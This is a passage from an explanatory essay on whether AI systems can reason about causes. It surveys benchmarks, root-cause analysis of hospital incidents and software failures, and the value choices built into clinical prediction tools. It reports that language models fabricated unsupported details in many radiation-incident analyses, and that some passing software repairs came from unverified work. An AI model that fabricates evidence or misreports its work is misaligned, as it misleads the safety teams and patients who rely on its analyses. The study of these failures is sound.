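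This matters in an investigation because the incidents most worth investigating are often those in which the usual explanation is wrong.

### Reasoning from a given structure

*LLMs Struggle to Balance Reasoning and World Knowledge in Causal Narrative Understanding* (Yamin, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would follow a story that contradicts common sense. In one story, a woman's stressful job leads to lack of sleep, which makes her unusually cheerful. A model asked whether the job led to her cheerfulness should say yes, because it did in the story. GPT-4o generally found the right causal relation only when that relation matched what usually happens. It also did much worse when a story mentioned effects before their causes, even though the wording made each causal link explicit. Three graduate students who read a sample of 150 stories recovered the correct order over 98%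 of the time.

A different procedure removed most of these errors. Yamin and colleagues asked the model to write out the whole causal diagram of the story, then used a separate program to answer the questions by following the diagram's arrows. Accuracy on the back-to-front stories rose by about 50%, matching accuracy on the ordinary ones. The gain disappeared when they gave the model both the diagram and the story. GPT-4o could evidently extract the causal structure, but did not reliably use it when it was also given the story.

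Models do better when the structure is small and the prompt states it outright. Dettki (2025), in *Reasoning Strategies and Robustness in Language Models*, gave over 20 models a set of tasks that psychologists had already given to people. Each task has two independent causes of one effect, so the effect is a collider. One complete item, reworded, goes like this:

> Sociologists study how features of a society influence one another. Imagine a world where high urbanization produces high socio-economic mobility, since big cities offer many chances to get ahead. Low interest in religion also produces high mobility, since people without religious restraint give in to greed and accumulate wealth. Either cause can work without the other. You observe a society with low mobility and low urbanization. On a scale from 0 (completely unlikely) to 100 (completely likely), how likely is it that interest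 in religion is low? Give only a number.

The answer should be lower than it would be without the observations, because low interest in religion would probably have raised mobility. Suppose, using invented figures, that half of all societies have low interest in religion, that this produces high mobility in 80% of them, and that nothing else is at work. Of 100 societies with low urbanization, 50 have low interest in religion, and 10 of those still have low mobility. The other 50 all have low mobility, so the answer would be 10 out of 60, or about 17%.

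The prompt gives no such figures, so no single number is correct. Dettki instead measured how closely the order of each model's answers matched the order of the human answers, and whether one causal model could account for all of an agent's answers. When models gave only a number, their rank correlation with people ranged from 0.34 to 0.85. When they first reasoned step by step, the lowest correlation was 0.69. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite rose from 0.34 to 0.85, while the strongest models gained little because their correlations were already high.

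People make systematic mistakes on these tasks, so a model can agree with them and still be wrong. If mobility is high, learning that urbanization, one of its causes, is also high should make the other cause, low interest in religion, less likely, because urbanization already explains the mobility. People make this adjustment only weakly, and many models made it more fully. When people know nothing about the effect, they also tend to let one cause affect their estimate of the other, even though the given causal structure rules this out. Many models did better in this case too.

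Recall is a poor explanation for these results, because the models did about as well when random ten-character strings replaced urbanization, religion and mobility. Dettki cannot rule out, though, that developers had trained some models on nonsense variables. Irrelevant sentences in the prompt made answers less consistent, and step-by-step reasoning restored much of the lost consistency. Most models also applied the causal rules more rigidly than people do, which Dettki considers a risk where the world itself is uncertain. The newest models tested were from the generation of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which is no longer the latest.

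Most incidents involve far more than three variables. *CausalityCheck* (Li, Duo and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on several kinds of task adapted from an existing set of causal questions. On complex tasks, the models still misidentified causal chains and relied on what usually happens. Working out the role of each variable is also difficult. *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) asked models to identify the supposed cause, the outcome, the background factors and the *mediators*, the steps through which a cause has its effect. An investigator who misses a mediator may also miss the easiest place to interrupt a failure. The answers were scored with F1, which penalises both misses and false alarms and has a maximum of 100. On everyday "what if" questions, GPT-5 scored 92.3 for causes and 87.4 for mediators. On questions about running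 computer code, it scored 69.3 and 63.2.

### Discovering causes from data

CausalPitfalls, a benchmark by Du and colleagues, is closer to the hospital manager's problem with the double-check. It has 75 datasets of more than 500 rows each, simulated from causal models so that the true effects are known. The questions cover 15 kinds of mistake, including Simpson's paradox and selection on a collider. Ten models either answered directly from the raw data or first wrote and ran code to analyse it. GPT-4o graded the answers against a rubric, and its grades differed from those of three statisticians by an average of 11% of the maximum score.

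The scores are percentages of the available points, for all questions and for two of the six categories.

| Model | All: direct | All: code | Confounding: direct | Confounding: code | Discovery: direct | Discovery: code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 40.7 | 43.0 | 41.4 | 62.0 | 37.0 | 26.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 25.2 | 37.3 | 17.3 | 47.1 | 16.4 | 23.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.4 | 31.8 | 20.1 | 37.2 | 13.5 | 16.2 |
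| Mistral 7B | 14.4 | 7.7 | 17.3 | 4.7 | 8.4 | 6.4 |

For the three stronger models in the table, code raised scores on confounding questions by 17 to 30 points. Once someone knows what to adjust for, the rest of a confounding question is arithmetic. Code helped these models much less with finding the direction or structure of causes, and the best of them did worse with code than without it. Averaged over all ten models, the largest gain, about 14 points, was on questions about whether a causal conclusion carries over to other populations or settings. Small models often wrote code that failed to run, but one attempt at debugging brought them back to about the scores they got by answering directly.

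The wording of the question also mattered. The easiest questions named the confounder and asked the model to adjust for it, while the hardest asked only whether the treatment affects the outcome. With code, o4-mini's score fell from 56.7% on the easiest to 32.8% on the hardest, so much of its success depended on a person supplying the causal assumption. All ten models have since been superseded, which makes the scores a poor guide to what current systems can do.

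Another benchmark, Corr2Cause, removes the arithmetic and the familiar names. Each prompt lists which of the variables A, B, C and so on are correlated and which are independent once others are known. The model must decide whether a causal claim holds in every diagram that fits the list. GPT-4 reached an F1 of 29.1. A small model trained on over 200,000 such questions reached 92.0, but models trained this way fail when only the variable names change.

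The preprint *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (Roy and Parbhoo, 2026) claims to prove that such failures are fundamental. The proof concerns *kernel predictors*, which turn each pair of question and candidate answer into a list of features, φ, and score the pair by a weighted sum of those features. The proof goes roughly as follows.

1. Two candidate answers that share almost all their text have almost the same features. If their similarity is at least 1 − δ and no feature list is longer than κ, the distance between the two lists is at most κ√(2δ). (This step also needs the two lists to have equal length, which the proof does not state.)
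2. The gap between the two scores cannot exceed this distance multiplied by the overall size of the weights, which is at most B.
3. So the gap is at most Bκ√(2δ).

With B = 10 and κ = 1, the gap can be at most 2 when δ is 0.02 and at most 0.2 when δ is 0.0002. Roy and Parbhoo estimate that δ shrinks with the square of the number of variables, so the right answer becomes harder to tell from the closest alternative as variables are added.

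The result depends on B staying fixed. Roy and Parbhoo justify this by assuming that training is in the "lazy regime", where it hardly changes the features. They apply this assumption to fine-tuning, training on preferences and learning from examples in a prompt. They acknowledge that the proof does not cover training that builds new features, so the theorem does not show that language models in general must fail.

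Roy and Parbhoo's main illustration is also mistaken, because it presents a chain, V₁ → V₂ → V₃, and a fork, V₁ ← V₂ → V₃, as diagrams that need opposite answers. Both produce the same pattern of correlations, so nobody could tell them apart from the correlations alone, whatever their training. Corr2Cause questions are about what holds in every diagram that fits the correlations, so the same question has the same answer for both.

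In their remedy, the model proposes several diagrams instead of saying which one is correct. A separate program then sends the model questions of the form "does this variable change if someone sets that one?", each time picking the question whose answer would best distinguish the diagrams. If two diagrams start with a probability of 0.5 each, and the program assumes that the model errs 10% of the time, an answer that fits only one of them moves the probabilities to 0.9 and 0.1. A second answer that fits the same diagram moves them to about 0.99 and 0.01. This procedure raised the F1 of GLM-5.1, a 2026 model, on Corr2Cause from 34.2 to 93.2 without further training.

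Roy and Parbhoo call these questions interventions, although the program only asks the same language model what would happen. The model has only the listed correlations to go on, because letters such as A and B carry no other information. Its answers therefore cannot determine the direction of an arrow when the correlations leave it open. The proof that the procedure finds the right diagram assumes that the model answers correctly more than half the time. The gain on Corr2Cause probably comes from splitting a hard deduction into small steps and having a program keep track of them, much as in the experiment with stories.

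They also report that the procedure's advantage grew with diagram size on a new test with up to 24 variables. On the largest diagrams, the procedure scored 79.8% and a fine-tuned model scored 35.1%. However, the correct answer to every question in that test is "no", so a program that always answered "no" would score 100%.

A test of active discovery has to let the system change something and observe the result. The *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (2026) lets GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 carry out a limited number of interventions. It compares them with the PC algorithm, a standard statistical method that infers causal arrows from patterns of independence, and with a version of PC that also intervenes. A baseline that guesses arrows without looking at the data scored 23.6%, and 16.9% with a lower density of arrows, so a low score may reflect no discovery.

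### What an adaptable agent must have learned

None of these experiments shows whether a system trained only to perform well could still learn a causal model. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that under certain conditions it must. They consider an agent that keeps making good decisions when interventions change variables in its environment. The agent knows which change has occurred but gets no practice under the new conditions. They measure its performance by *regret*, the difference between the expected value of the agent's decision and that of the best possible one. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already received some treatment, and who must still judge which are at high risk.

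The proof shows how to recover the causal model from the agent's decisions. Suppose an agent predicts whether a dose will go wrong and gets a point for being right, so it should predict an error whenever the probability is above 0.5. An observer tells it that, with probability q, someone will deliberately spoil the dose, and that otherwise a nurse will give it without a double-check. If r is the error rate without checks, the probability of an error is q + (1 − q)r. The observer raises q until the agent changes its prediction. At that point the probability is 0.5, so

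r = (0.5 − q) / (1 − q)

If the agent switches at q = 0.468, r is about 6%. The observer then repeats the procedure with a compulsory check. If the agent now switches at 0.485, the error rate with checks is about 3%. These are the effects the previous section calculated by assuming that the drug's risk was the only confounder. If workload explained the errors and checking did nothing, a perfect agent would switch at about 0.480 both times. The observer has learned the effect of checking without seeing any doses, so the agent must already have contained that information.

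Richens and Everitt prove that, for almost all environments, if an agent has no regret after its environment changes, its decisions determine the whole causal diagram, and all the probabilities, for the variables that influence its success. If the agent has a little regret, its decisions determine an approximate model, which may leave out weak causal links. Conversely, anyone with a good causal model can work out good decisions after such changes. The theorem does not establish how the agent stores this information, and the agent need not contain anything that looks like a diagram.

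The conditions are demanding because the agent must cope with changes to every variable in the environment, alone and in random mixtures. Its decision must also not alter the factors that determine its success, a requirement that suits diagnosis but not treatment. Richens and Everitt expected that they could drop this second restriction, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper whose title claims the result "even under mediation".

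Their theorem is compatible with Roy and Parbhoo's because Richens and Everitt describe only what an agent must have learned if it adapts well. They do not claim that any particular training will produce such an agent. They add that an agent cannot learn a causal model, and so cannot adapt in this way, if its training data do not determine that model, which agrees with the causal hierarchy theorem. If Roy and Parbhoo are right about lazily trained predictors, those predictors will fail under some changes of environment.

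*Revisiting Causal Reasoning in Language Models through Controlled Synthetic Worlds* suggests that language models don't yet meet the condition. It generates a simulated world with known causal rules, describes events in it as text and trains language models on the descriptions. Training on the descriptions is closer to how models normally acquire knowledge than reading a story in a prompt, and the models cannot have read about the world before because it was generated for the study. The models learned individual causal rules, and they coped with changed conditions if their training had included some examples of those conditions. But they struggled to combine rules into new causal chains, handle scenarios with a new structure and transfer what they had learned to related tasks.

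The theorem about adaptable agents implies that a function that adapted well enough would have to contain causal knowledge. This is another reason to doubt premise 4, that no function fitted to data supplies such knowledge. Whether a particular system contains it is an empirical question, and, as with the pneumonia models, accuracy on familiar cases isn't enough evidence to answer it.

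## Root-cause analysis with AI in hospitals and computer systems

In the experiments on causal questions, researchers told the models which events or variables to consider. But when an investigator starts work on the morning after the sedative overdose, nobody knows which facts matter, and some of them haven't been written down.

*Augmenting patient safety surveillance in radiation oncology* (Wang, De Ornelas and colleagues, 2026) describes how specialists who treat cancer with radiation investigate an incident. A team from several disciplines gathers evidence, builds a timeline, repeatedly asks why things happened, identifies contributing factors and chooses corrective actions. Other safety work follows much the same order.

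How far AI can trace a chain of causes depends on what information it has access to. A *text-only model* has only the account someone pastes into the prompt. An *agent* is a language model that uses tools over many steps, for example to search a log. A person on site can also look around and talk to people.

### The steps of an investigation

Suppose the nurse drew the sedative from a vial ten times as concentrated as the usual one. If the incident report doesn't mention the vial, a text-only model may still suggest look-alike packaging because it is a well-known cause of such errors, but that would be a guess. An agent could read the pump's log, the pharmacy's orders and the staff roster if the hospital keeps them and grants access. Someone on the ward can open the drawer and find the two vials side by side. People miss evidence too. Wang and colleagues note that clinical staff often file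 incomplete initial reports, and staff who fear punishment have a reason to leave things out.

Computer systems usually supply too much evidence. Gopal and Krishnan (2026), in *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?*, extracted roughly two gigabytes of records for a single half-hour failure window, far more than a model can take in at once or an engineer could read. Agents therefore write code to search the records. *EviRCA* (2026) describes such open-ended searching as resource-intensive and unstable, and uses a fixed program to extract the evidence so that the model only has to reason about the result. But *Fault-Free Profiles and Decision-Level Training for Root Cause Analysis* (2026) points out that a model choosing among preselected signals cannot find a cause that the selection left out.

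A text-only model can arrange the events in a report into a timeline. An agent can merge timestamps from several systems, which is tedious for people. A person can ask the nurse what happened between two entries, and may learn that the pump's clock runs eight minutes slow. A timeline rules out some causes, since a cause can't follow its effect, but the earliest anomaly isn't necessarily the cause, because large computer systems always have some routine faults unrelated to the incident. Gopal and Krishnan instructed their agent to favour the earliest anomalies. When they deleted that instruction, the agent solved a net eight more failures, though they report this only as an observation.

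The team then asks why the nurse used the strong vial (the labels look almost the same), why both vials were in one drawer (the pharmacy had changed supplier) and why nobody noticed (nobody inspects new packaging). Each question has several true answers, so two competent teams can find different causes, and a team tends to stop asking when it reaches the limits of its knowledge. Its members also know the outcome, so the warning signs look clearer to them than they did to the nurse that night.

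A text-only model can write such a chain in seconds, but without checking that its plausible answers are true. An agent could look up whether the pharmacy changed supplier. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026), on heavy-vehicle software, divides the work among several agents. One reconstructs the timeline and draws a *fault tree*, a diagram of the combinations of conditions that could have produced the failure. Another asks the "why" questions to find alternative explanations. A third looks for a recent code change that caused the failure and names one only if it finds evidence for it.

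Next, the team separates root causes from contributing causes. In common usage, removing a root cause would have prevented the event and would prevent others like it, whereas a contributing cause made the event more likely or worse. The boundary is partly a convention, like the Shapley shares described earlier. The team might call the vials the root cause and the short-staffed night a contributing cause, though a nurses' union and a finance director might disagree about which is which. A text-only model can rely only on what the report emphasizes. An agent with a year of records could count the equally short-staffed nights without an overdose. People on the ward know which rules are routinely broken, but they also have colleagues and budgets to protect.

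Finally, the team chooses a corrective action and checks that it works. A text-only model, an agent and a ward manager could all propose separate drawers for the two vials, but someone has to intervene to test the proposal. In a computer system, an engineer, or an agent with permission, can undo a suspected change in a test copy and see whether the failure disappears. A hospital has to make the change and wait. If such overdoses happen at random about once a year, there is a 37% chance (e⁻¹) of a year without one even if the new drawers do nothing. It takes three years without an overdose to bring that chance down to 5% (e⁻³). Human investigators can therefore rarely show that they found the right cause, so their conclusions are an uncertain standard for researchers to grade AI against.

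### Nineteen radiation incidents

In a study published in September 2026, Wang and colleagues tested four models on root-cause analysis, using 19 published cases from a confidential reporting system managed by the American Society for Radiation Oncology. Each case has a narrative of what happened, followed by an analysis from a national panel of safety experts, usually with causes, lessons and recommended actions. The models received only the narrative. The researchers asked them for a chronological sequence with three "whys", a cause-and-effect diagram, and statements of the root and contributing causes.

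Five medical physicists with experience of incident analysis rated the answers without knowing which model had produced them. Two physicists rated each case.

| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | Grok 3 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision: share of the model's causes that matched the panel's report | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Recall: share of the panel's causes that the model found | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
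| Share of the model's causes that the physicists judged correct | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Cases with fabricated content | 11% | 32% | 29% | 61% |
| Overall rating out of 5 | 4.82 | 4.26 | 4.26 | 3.76 |

About seven of every ten causes that Gemini 2.5 Pro listed matched the panel's report, and the physicists judged about nine to be correct. They accepted some causes that the panel had left out, so the human analysis was incomplete. But the physicists could not investigate at the hospitals, so they judged only whether a cause fitted the account. The recall figures may be slightly too high, because Wang and colleagues counted the model's matching points, and a model that stated one cause in two ways could get credit twice. The differences between models in precision and recall were small enough to be due to chance, unlike the differences in fabrication.

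Wang and colleagues also used a program to measure how similar each answer was in meaning to the whole published analysis. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.80 and o3 scored 0.79, although o3 had fabricated something in far more of its answers. An automatic comparison of texts would therefore have missed the difference in fabrication, which matters most to a safety committee.

Two raters judged each case, so each model received 38 verdicts on fabrication. The percentages in the table correspond to 4, 12, 11 and 23 of those verdicts. Wang and colleagues describe the fabrications as generally minor, typically explanatory details that the narrative did not support, but they did not measure severity. In a causal analysis, an unsupported detail may be what makes a proposed cause convincing.

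The two physicists agreed on whether an answer contained fabrications 79% of the time. On the five-point scales for qualities such as logical reasoning, they gave the same score in only 43% to 51% of cases and scores within one point of each other in 76% to 83%. Wang and colleagues attribute the variation partly to the physicists' differing clinical experience. Experts who differ this much when scoring a finished analysis would probably also differ when writing their own. A later section discusses how reliably reviewers catch a machine's errors.

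In one case, a model produced no root-cause analysis despite the instruction to write one, while the other three supplied causes. Experts who reviewed the case again confirmed that the "incident" was a routine alert during daily imaging, with no harm to the patient and no failure in the workflow. The model that gave no cause was correct, but it failed every measure in the study. Any benchmark that requires a cause for every case will penalize this answer. A hospital committee convened to find a cause may feel some of the same pressure to name one.

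Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the narratives may already contain the causal clues, in which case the models were summarising more than reasoning. This seems likely because the published cases are teaching material, and an editor who knows the lesson of a case will tend to keep the facts that lead to it. The models also did slightly better on longer narratives, as one would expect if they drew the causes from the text. Wang and colleagues therefore regard the scores as probably a best case.

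The models may also have seen the published cases during training. Wang and colleagues think the differences between the models' results are evidence against this, but the results could also differ because some models memorised more than others. Wang and colleagues also got satisfactory results on two unpublished incidents from their own institution, although no expert had written a reference analysis for comparison.

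So the study supports using a model to draft an analysis from a good account, with a person checking each cause. It offers little evidence about finding causes that the account leaves out. Wang and colleagues believe that language models inherently cannot do the rest of a root-cause analysis, including reviewing system logs. That is true of the text-only models they tested, but newer models have since replaced those, and agents routinely review logs in computer systems.

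### Failures with a known cause

Many online services consist of dozens of small programs, or *microservices*, that call one another. Engineers can break one on purpose, say by overloading its disk, and record what happens to the rest. Since they caused the failure, they know its root cause. Nobody can ethically harm patients with sedatives on purpose, so hospital studies have to rely on a panel's opinion about the cause.

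Such systems keep records about themselves, called *telemetry*, which include measurements such as memory use, written logs, and traces that follow a request from one service to the next. *OpenRCA* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) collected 335 failures from three companies' systems, with 68 gigabytes of telemetry. The best system tested, an agent using Claude 3.5, solved 11.34% of the failures. Human records needed correcting too, and three engineers discarded 77 of 412 failures with a recorded cause because the telemetry was missing, pointed to no cause or pointed to a different one.

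According to Gopal and Krishnan, the best published system has since scored between 34% and 47% on the three parts of OpenRCA, but only between 10% and 16% without its knowledge base. They ran an experiment to find out what an agent lacks when it fails. It might lack a disciplined procedure, as *Fault-Free Profiles and Decision-Level Training for Root Cause Analysis* suggests when it reports that unguided models skip components or accept the first anomaly they find. It might instead not know which signals point to which fault.

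Gopal and Krishnan tested an agent based on GPT-5.2 on 78 failures, giving it the same extracted evidence each time but different guidance. With a five-step procedure, it solved 11. Adding rules about the signs of particular faults raised this to 28. With neither, it solved 22, so the procedure may have made it worse, though that difference could be due to chance. The rules came from a sister system's failures whose causes were already on record. Causal knowledge from past cases therefore helped the agent most, which fits the earlier argument that such knowledge must come from somewhere other than the raw records.

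*Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell et al., 2026) isolated the models' reasoning by giving them ready-made alerts and a map of the system's parts. Six models that companies can run on their own computers attempted 48,000 diagnoses. The best model, Qwen 3 32B, named the right part and the right type of fault among its three guesses in 36% of cases on a system with 24 parts and 9% on a system with 60 parts. Random guessing would have scored 6% and 0.4%, respectively.

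Letting the models look things up step by step did not reliably improve these scores, and it often made small models much worse. Withholding the traces often helped, apparently because the traces led the models to focus on calls between services and miss other connections, such as two services running on the same machine.

GPT-5 then searched 3,073 records of the models' reasoning for 16 kinds of failure. Correct answers were at least 45% less likely when a model had settled on one hypothesis too early, repeated itself without progress, picked its evidence arbitrarily or kept a belief that later evidence contradicted. These are associations, so a hard case might explain both the bad reasoning and the wrong answer. Human investigators make most of these mistakes too.

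The easier benchmarks had made automated methods look better than they were. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Microservice RCA with a Fault Propagation-Aware Benchmark* (2025) found that in most cases from existing datasets, the broken service also showed the most prominent symptom, so a program could find it by simple correlation. The resulting benchmark, RCABench, has faults whose effects spread further.

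Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) used 500 of its cases in *Beyond Fault Localization*, an August 2026 study. They ran nine agent designs with Qwen 3.5 Plus, and one of those designs again with Claude Sonnet 4.6. They also marked each fault's route from the broken service to the visible symptom, to compare it with the route the agent reported. Five of the ten combinations are shown here.

| Agent and model | Right service named | Score for links, when right | Right at 2 steps from the symptom | Right at 5 steps |
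|---|---|---|---|---|
| mABC, Qwen | 42.6% | 0.15 | 53.3% | 42.9% |
| OpenRCA's agent, Qwen | 46.6% | 0.36 | 58.6% | 19.0% |
| Claude Code, Qwen | 79.6% | 0.65 | 89.5% | 57.1% |
| ThinkDepth.ai, Qwen | 79.2% | 0.66 | 85.5% | 57.1% |
| ThinkDepth.ai, Sonnet | 90.0% | 0.67 | 88.2% | 85.7% |

Agents built for general research or programming did better than those built for root-cause analysis, apparently because they were free to keep querying as evidence came in. Most did worse when the cause was further from the symptom, but the one using Sonnet did almost as well. The five-step figures are rough because they probably come from just 21 cases, as all of them are multiples of 1/21. The Sonnet agent cost $4.64 per failure, compared with $0.21 for the same agent using Qwen. Lu and colleagues compared agents only with one another, so the table doesn't show how an on-call engineer would have done.

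The two models failed differently. In 68% of its 104 wrong diagnoses with ThinkDepth.ai, Qwen blamed a link between services without ever testing that link. Sonnet tended to collect the evidence but misread it. In 86% of its 50 wrong diagnoses, it misinterpreted a record, which could make it reverse the direction of the fault between the calling service and the one receiving the call. Both models sometimes assumed that a service was healthy when it had stopped reporting. A hospital makes the same mistake if it assumes that a ward that files no incident reports is its safest.

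Lu and colleagues turned these findings into a set of checks. The agent gets an overview of the available data before its first query, and it must audit its reasoning before it starts and again before it answers. The share of correct diagnoses rose by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points in all 14 combinations of agent, model and benchmark they tried. The checks made untested links and abandoned searches less common but did not significantly reduce misreadings.

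### The right cause by the wrong path

The table's F1 score for links was never above 0.67, even though it covers only the cases in which the agent named the right service. This score compares the causal links an agent reports with the real ones. Suppose an overloaded disk slows a database, the database delays the order service, the order service delays the checkout, and customers see an error page. An agent reports that the database delayed the checkout directly and that the checkout caused the error page. It has named the root cause and three of the four affected parts, so its F1 for parts is 2 × 3 / (3 + 4), or 0.86. It reported two links, and only one of them is among the three real links, so its F1 for links is 2 × 1 / (2 + 3), or 0.40.

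*OpenRCA 2.0* (Fang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured the same gap across 11 models and 500 failures. Fang and colleagues knew which fault had been injected, so they could establish the real path by following the fault's effects forward instead of inferring it backward from the symptoms. On average, the models named at least one correct root-cause service in 76.0% of cases, and connected it to the symptom by a verified path in 61.5%. Lu and colleagues cite the 76.0% as a share of agents, but *OpenRCA 2.0* gives both figures as shares of cases. If both are shares of all cases, as the wording suggests, then in about one in five cases where the models named a correct service, they did not connect it to the symptom by a verified path.

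In the same results, the models identified the exact set of root causes in only 20.7% of cases, an even larger gap that has attracted less attention. Most hospital incidents have several root causes, and naming one is much easier than naming all of them without adding false ones.

Some correct answers may therefore be lucky. *A Multi-Dataset Benchmark for Evaluating LLM Agents in Microservice Failure Diagnosis* (2026) argues that a benchmark which checks only the final cause cannot show whether an agent reasoned from evidence or got lucky with keywords. *DataTrace* (2026) cites a similar finding in software repair, where 0.5% to 23.2% of the repairs that passed their tests, depending on the model, came from chaotic or unverified work.

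Checking that a path is possible is also not enough to confirm a diagnosis. Riddell and colleagues scored a path as valid if its connections existed on the map of the system, whether or not the fault had travelled along them. On the larger system, Llama 3.3 gave a valid path among its three guesses in up to 73% of cases, but in the same runs it named the right part and type of fault in under 2% of cases. Most of the routes it described were possible but started in the wrong place.

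The path from the root cause to the failure matters less in an emergency. An engineer who knows the database is at fault can restart it without knowing how its delay reached the customers. The path matters more for preventing the next failure, because investigators often can't change the root cause. In the overdose case, the hospital may have no say over the manufacturer's labels, so it has to interrupt the path between the labels and the patient.

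Suppose two analyses both name the labels as the root cause. In the first, the nurse took the wrong vial from a drawer that held both strengths, and separate drawers would have prevented the overdose. In the second, the hospital already had separate drawers, but a pharmacy technician had put a strong vial in the drawer for weak ones, and the nurse trusted the drawer. A check at restocking would have helped there. A benchmark that scores only the root cause would give both analyses full marks.

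Investigators can also check a stated path before they spend money on a remedy. If the mix-up happened at restocking, there may be more strong vials in the wrong drawer, and the restocking log should have an entry from before the nurse's shift. An agent can search the log for that entry, and someone on the ward can check the drawer.

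## How values enter a machine's recommendation

Suppose the investigators find that a pharmacy technician put the strong vial in the wrong drawer, and that a check at restocking would probably have prevented the overdose. Whether the hospital ought to introduce the check also depends on how bad an overdose is, what else the pharmacists could do with the time it would take, and how much protection the hospital owes its patients.

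In the eighteenth century, the Scottish philosopher David Hume argued that it is not obvious how to get from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be. *Hume's law* is the thesis that no moral conclusion follows from purely factual premises, so at least one premise has to state a value. Ethical naturalists reject a sharp division between facts and values because they think moral properties are natural properties. But they too need a premise that connects facts to values, such as that avoidable suffering is bad.

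Hume's law applies to people as well as to software. A pharmacist who knew every fact about the drawers would still need a view about what matters. No recommendation follows from a readmission score of 0.25 alone, or from a doctor's estimate of 25%. If a system does recommend something, or a hospital lets its output trigger an action, that recommendation or action depends on a value premise, which often enters through a design decision that looks purely technical.

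### Choosing what to predict

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to find candidates. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one widely used product. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply tools like it to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

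The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their risk score was above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

Such a programme should go to the patients who would benefit most from it. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that finding them is a causal problem, because it requires estimating the difference the programme would make to each patient. Health systems avoid this problem by assuming that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most. The manufacturer then replaced need with a patient's total medical costs in the following year, which insurance claims record precisely. Costs became the *label*, the outcome that the fitting procedure tries to match, so the software ranked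 patients by predicted costs rather than by expected benefit.

The software predicted costs well. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. The software did not use race as an input. Yet at the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients' costs were $1,801 lower per year than those of White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including difficulty getting to appointments, lower trust in the health system and discrimination by doctors. Because less money was spent on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, an accurate forecast of costs had to understate how ill Black patients were.

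The researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until Black and White patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients automatically identified for the programme from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They also trained three new models on the hospital's data, again excluding race, and changed only the label. The table shows the share of each outcome that the highest-scoring 3% of patients accounted for, and the share of those patients who were Black.

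| Label | All costs | Avoidable costs | Active chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model predicted its own label better than the other models did, but only by a few percentage points. Yet the share of Black patients in the top group almost doubled between the first row and the last. More data would not show which label is right, because that depends on what the programme is for. Obermeyer and colleagues consider the manufacturer's choice reasonable in one respect, since one aim of the programme was to reduce costs. A hospital that mainly wants to treat the sickest patients needs a different label.

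The finding of bias also depends on the choice of standard. The scores treated the two groups about equally when judged by future cost, but unequally when judged by health. The researchers chose health because the tool's stated goal was to predict complex health needs. In an essay for Hanken, a Finnish business school, the management professor Frank den Hond argues more generally that people choose and construct data. He says users should therefore examine what values went into the data and whether the data are reasonable proxies for what matters.

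After Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, it repeated their analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then replaced the cost label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, and left the rest of the model unchanged. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

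Software can help people choose a label. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* presents AEquity, a method for comparing candidate labels. The paper reports that AEquity could identify the least biased one from the records of 1,024 patients. Somebody still had to list the candidates and decide that a difference between equally sick patients counts against a label.

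### Choosing when to act

Even a perfect forecast of illness doesn't determine how high a risk must be before anyone acts on it. Suppose a patient has probability p of developing a serious complication without treatment, and treatment reliably prevents it. Treating a patient who didn't need it is a false positive, with harm C_FP, and failing to treat a patient who did need it is a false negative, with harm C_FN.

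If the doctor treats, there is a probability of 1 − p that the treatment was needless, so the expected harm is (1 − p) × C_FP. If the doctor doesn't treat, the expected harm is p × C_FN. Treating is better when

(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

Adding p × C_FP to both sides gives

C_FP < p × (C_FP + C_FN)

and dividing by the sum in brackets gives the rule:

treat if p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two harms. If a missed case is nine times as bad as a needless treatment, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. If it is four times as bad, the threshold is 1/(1 + 4), or 20%.

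If a patient's risk is 15% and the harm of a needless treatment counts as 1, treating has an expected harm of 0.85. Not treating has an expected harm of 0.15 × 9 = 1.35 on the first view and 0.15 × 4 = 0.60 on the second. The doctor should therefore treat on the first view but not on the second, even though the 15% is correct on both views. A more accurate risk estimate would not settle the disagreement.

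The rule also works in reverse, to infer from an existing threshold how a hospital weighs harms, but only if we know what the action achieves. The discharge software in the first section booked a phone call for every patient with a score above 0.2. If a call always prevented a readmission, that threshold would imply that a missed readmission is only four times as bad as a needless call, which hardly anyone would accept. But suppose a call prevents just one readmission in twenty. Of 100 patients with a score of 0.2, 20 would return, so calling all 100 would prevent one readmission. The threshold would then imply that a readmission is 100 times as bad as having to make a call.

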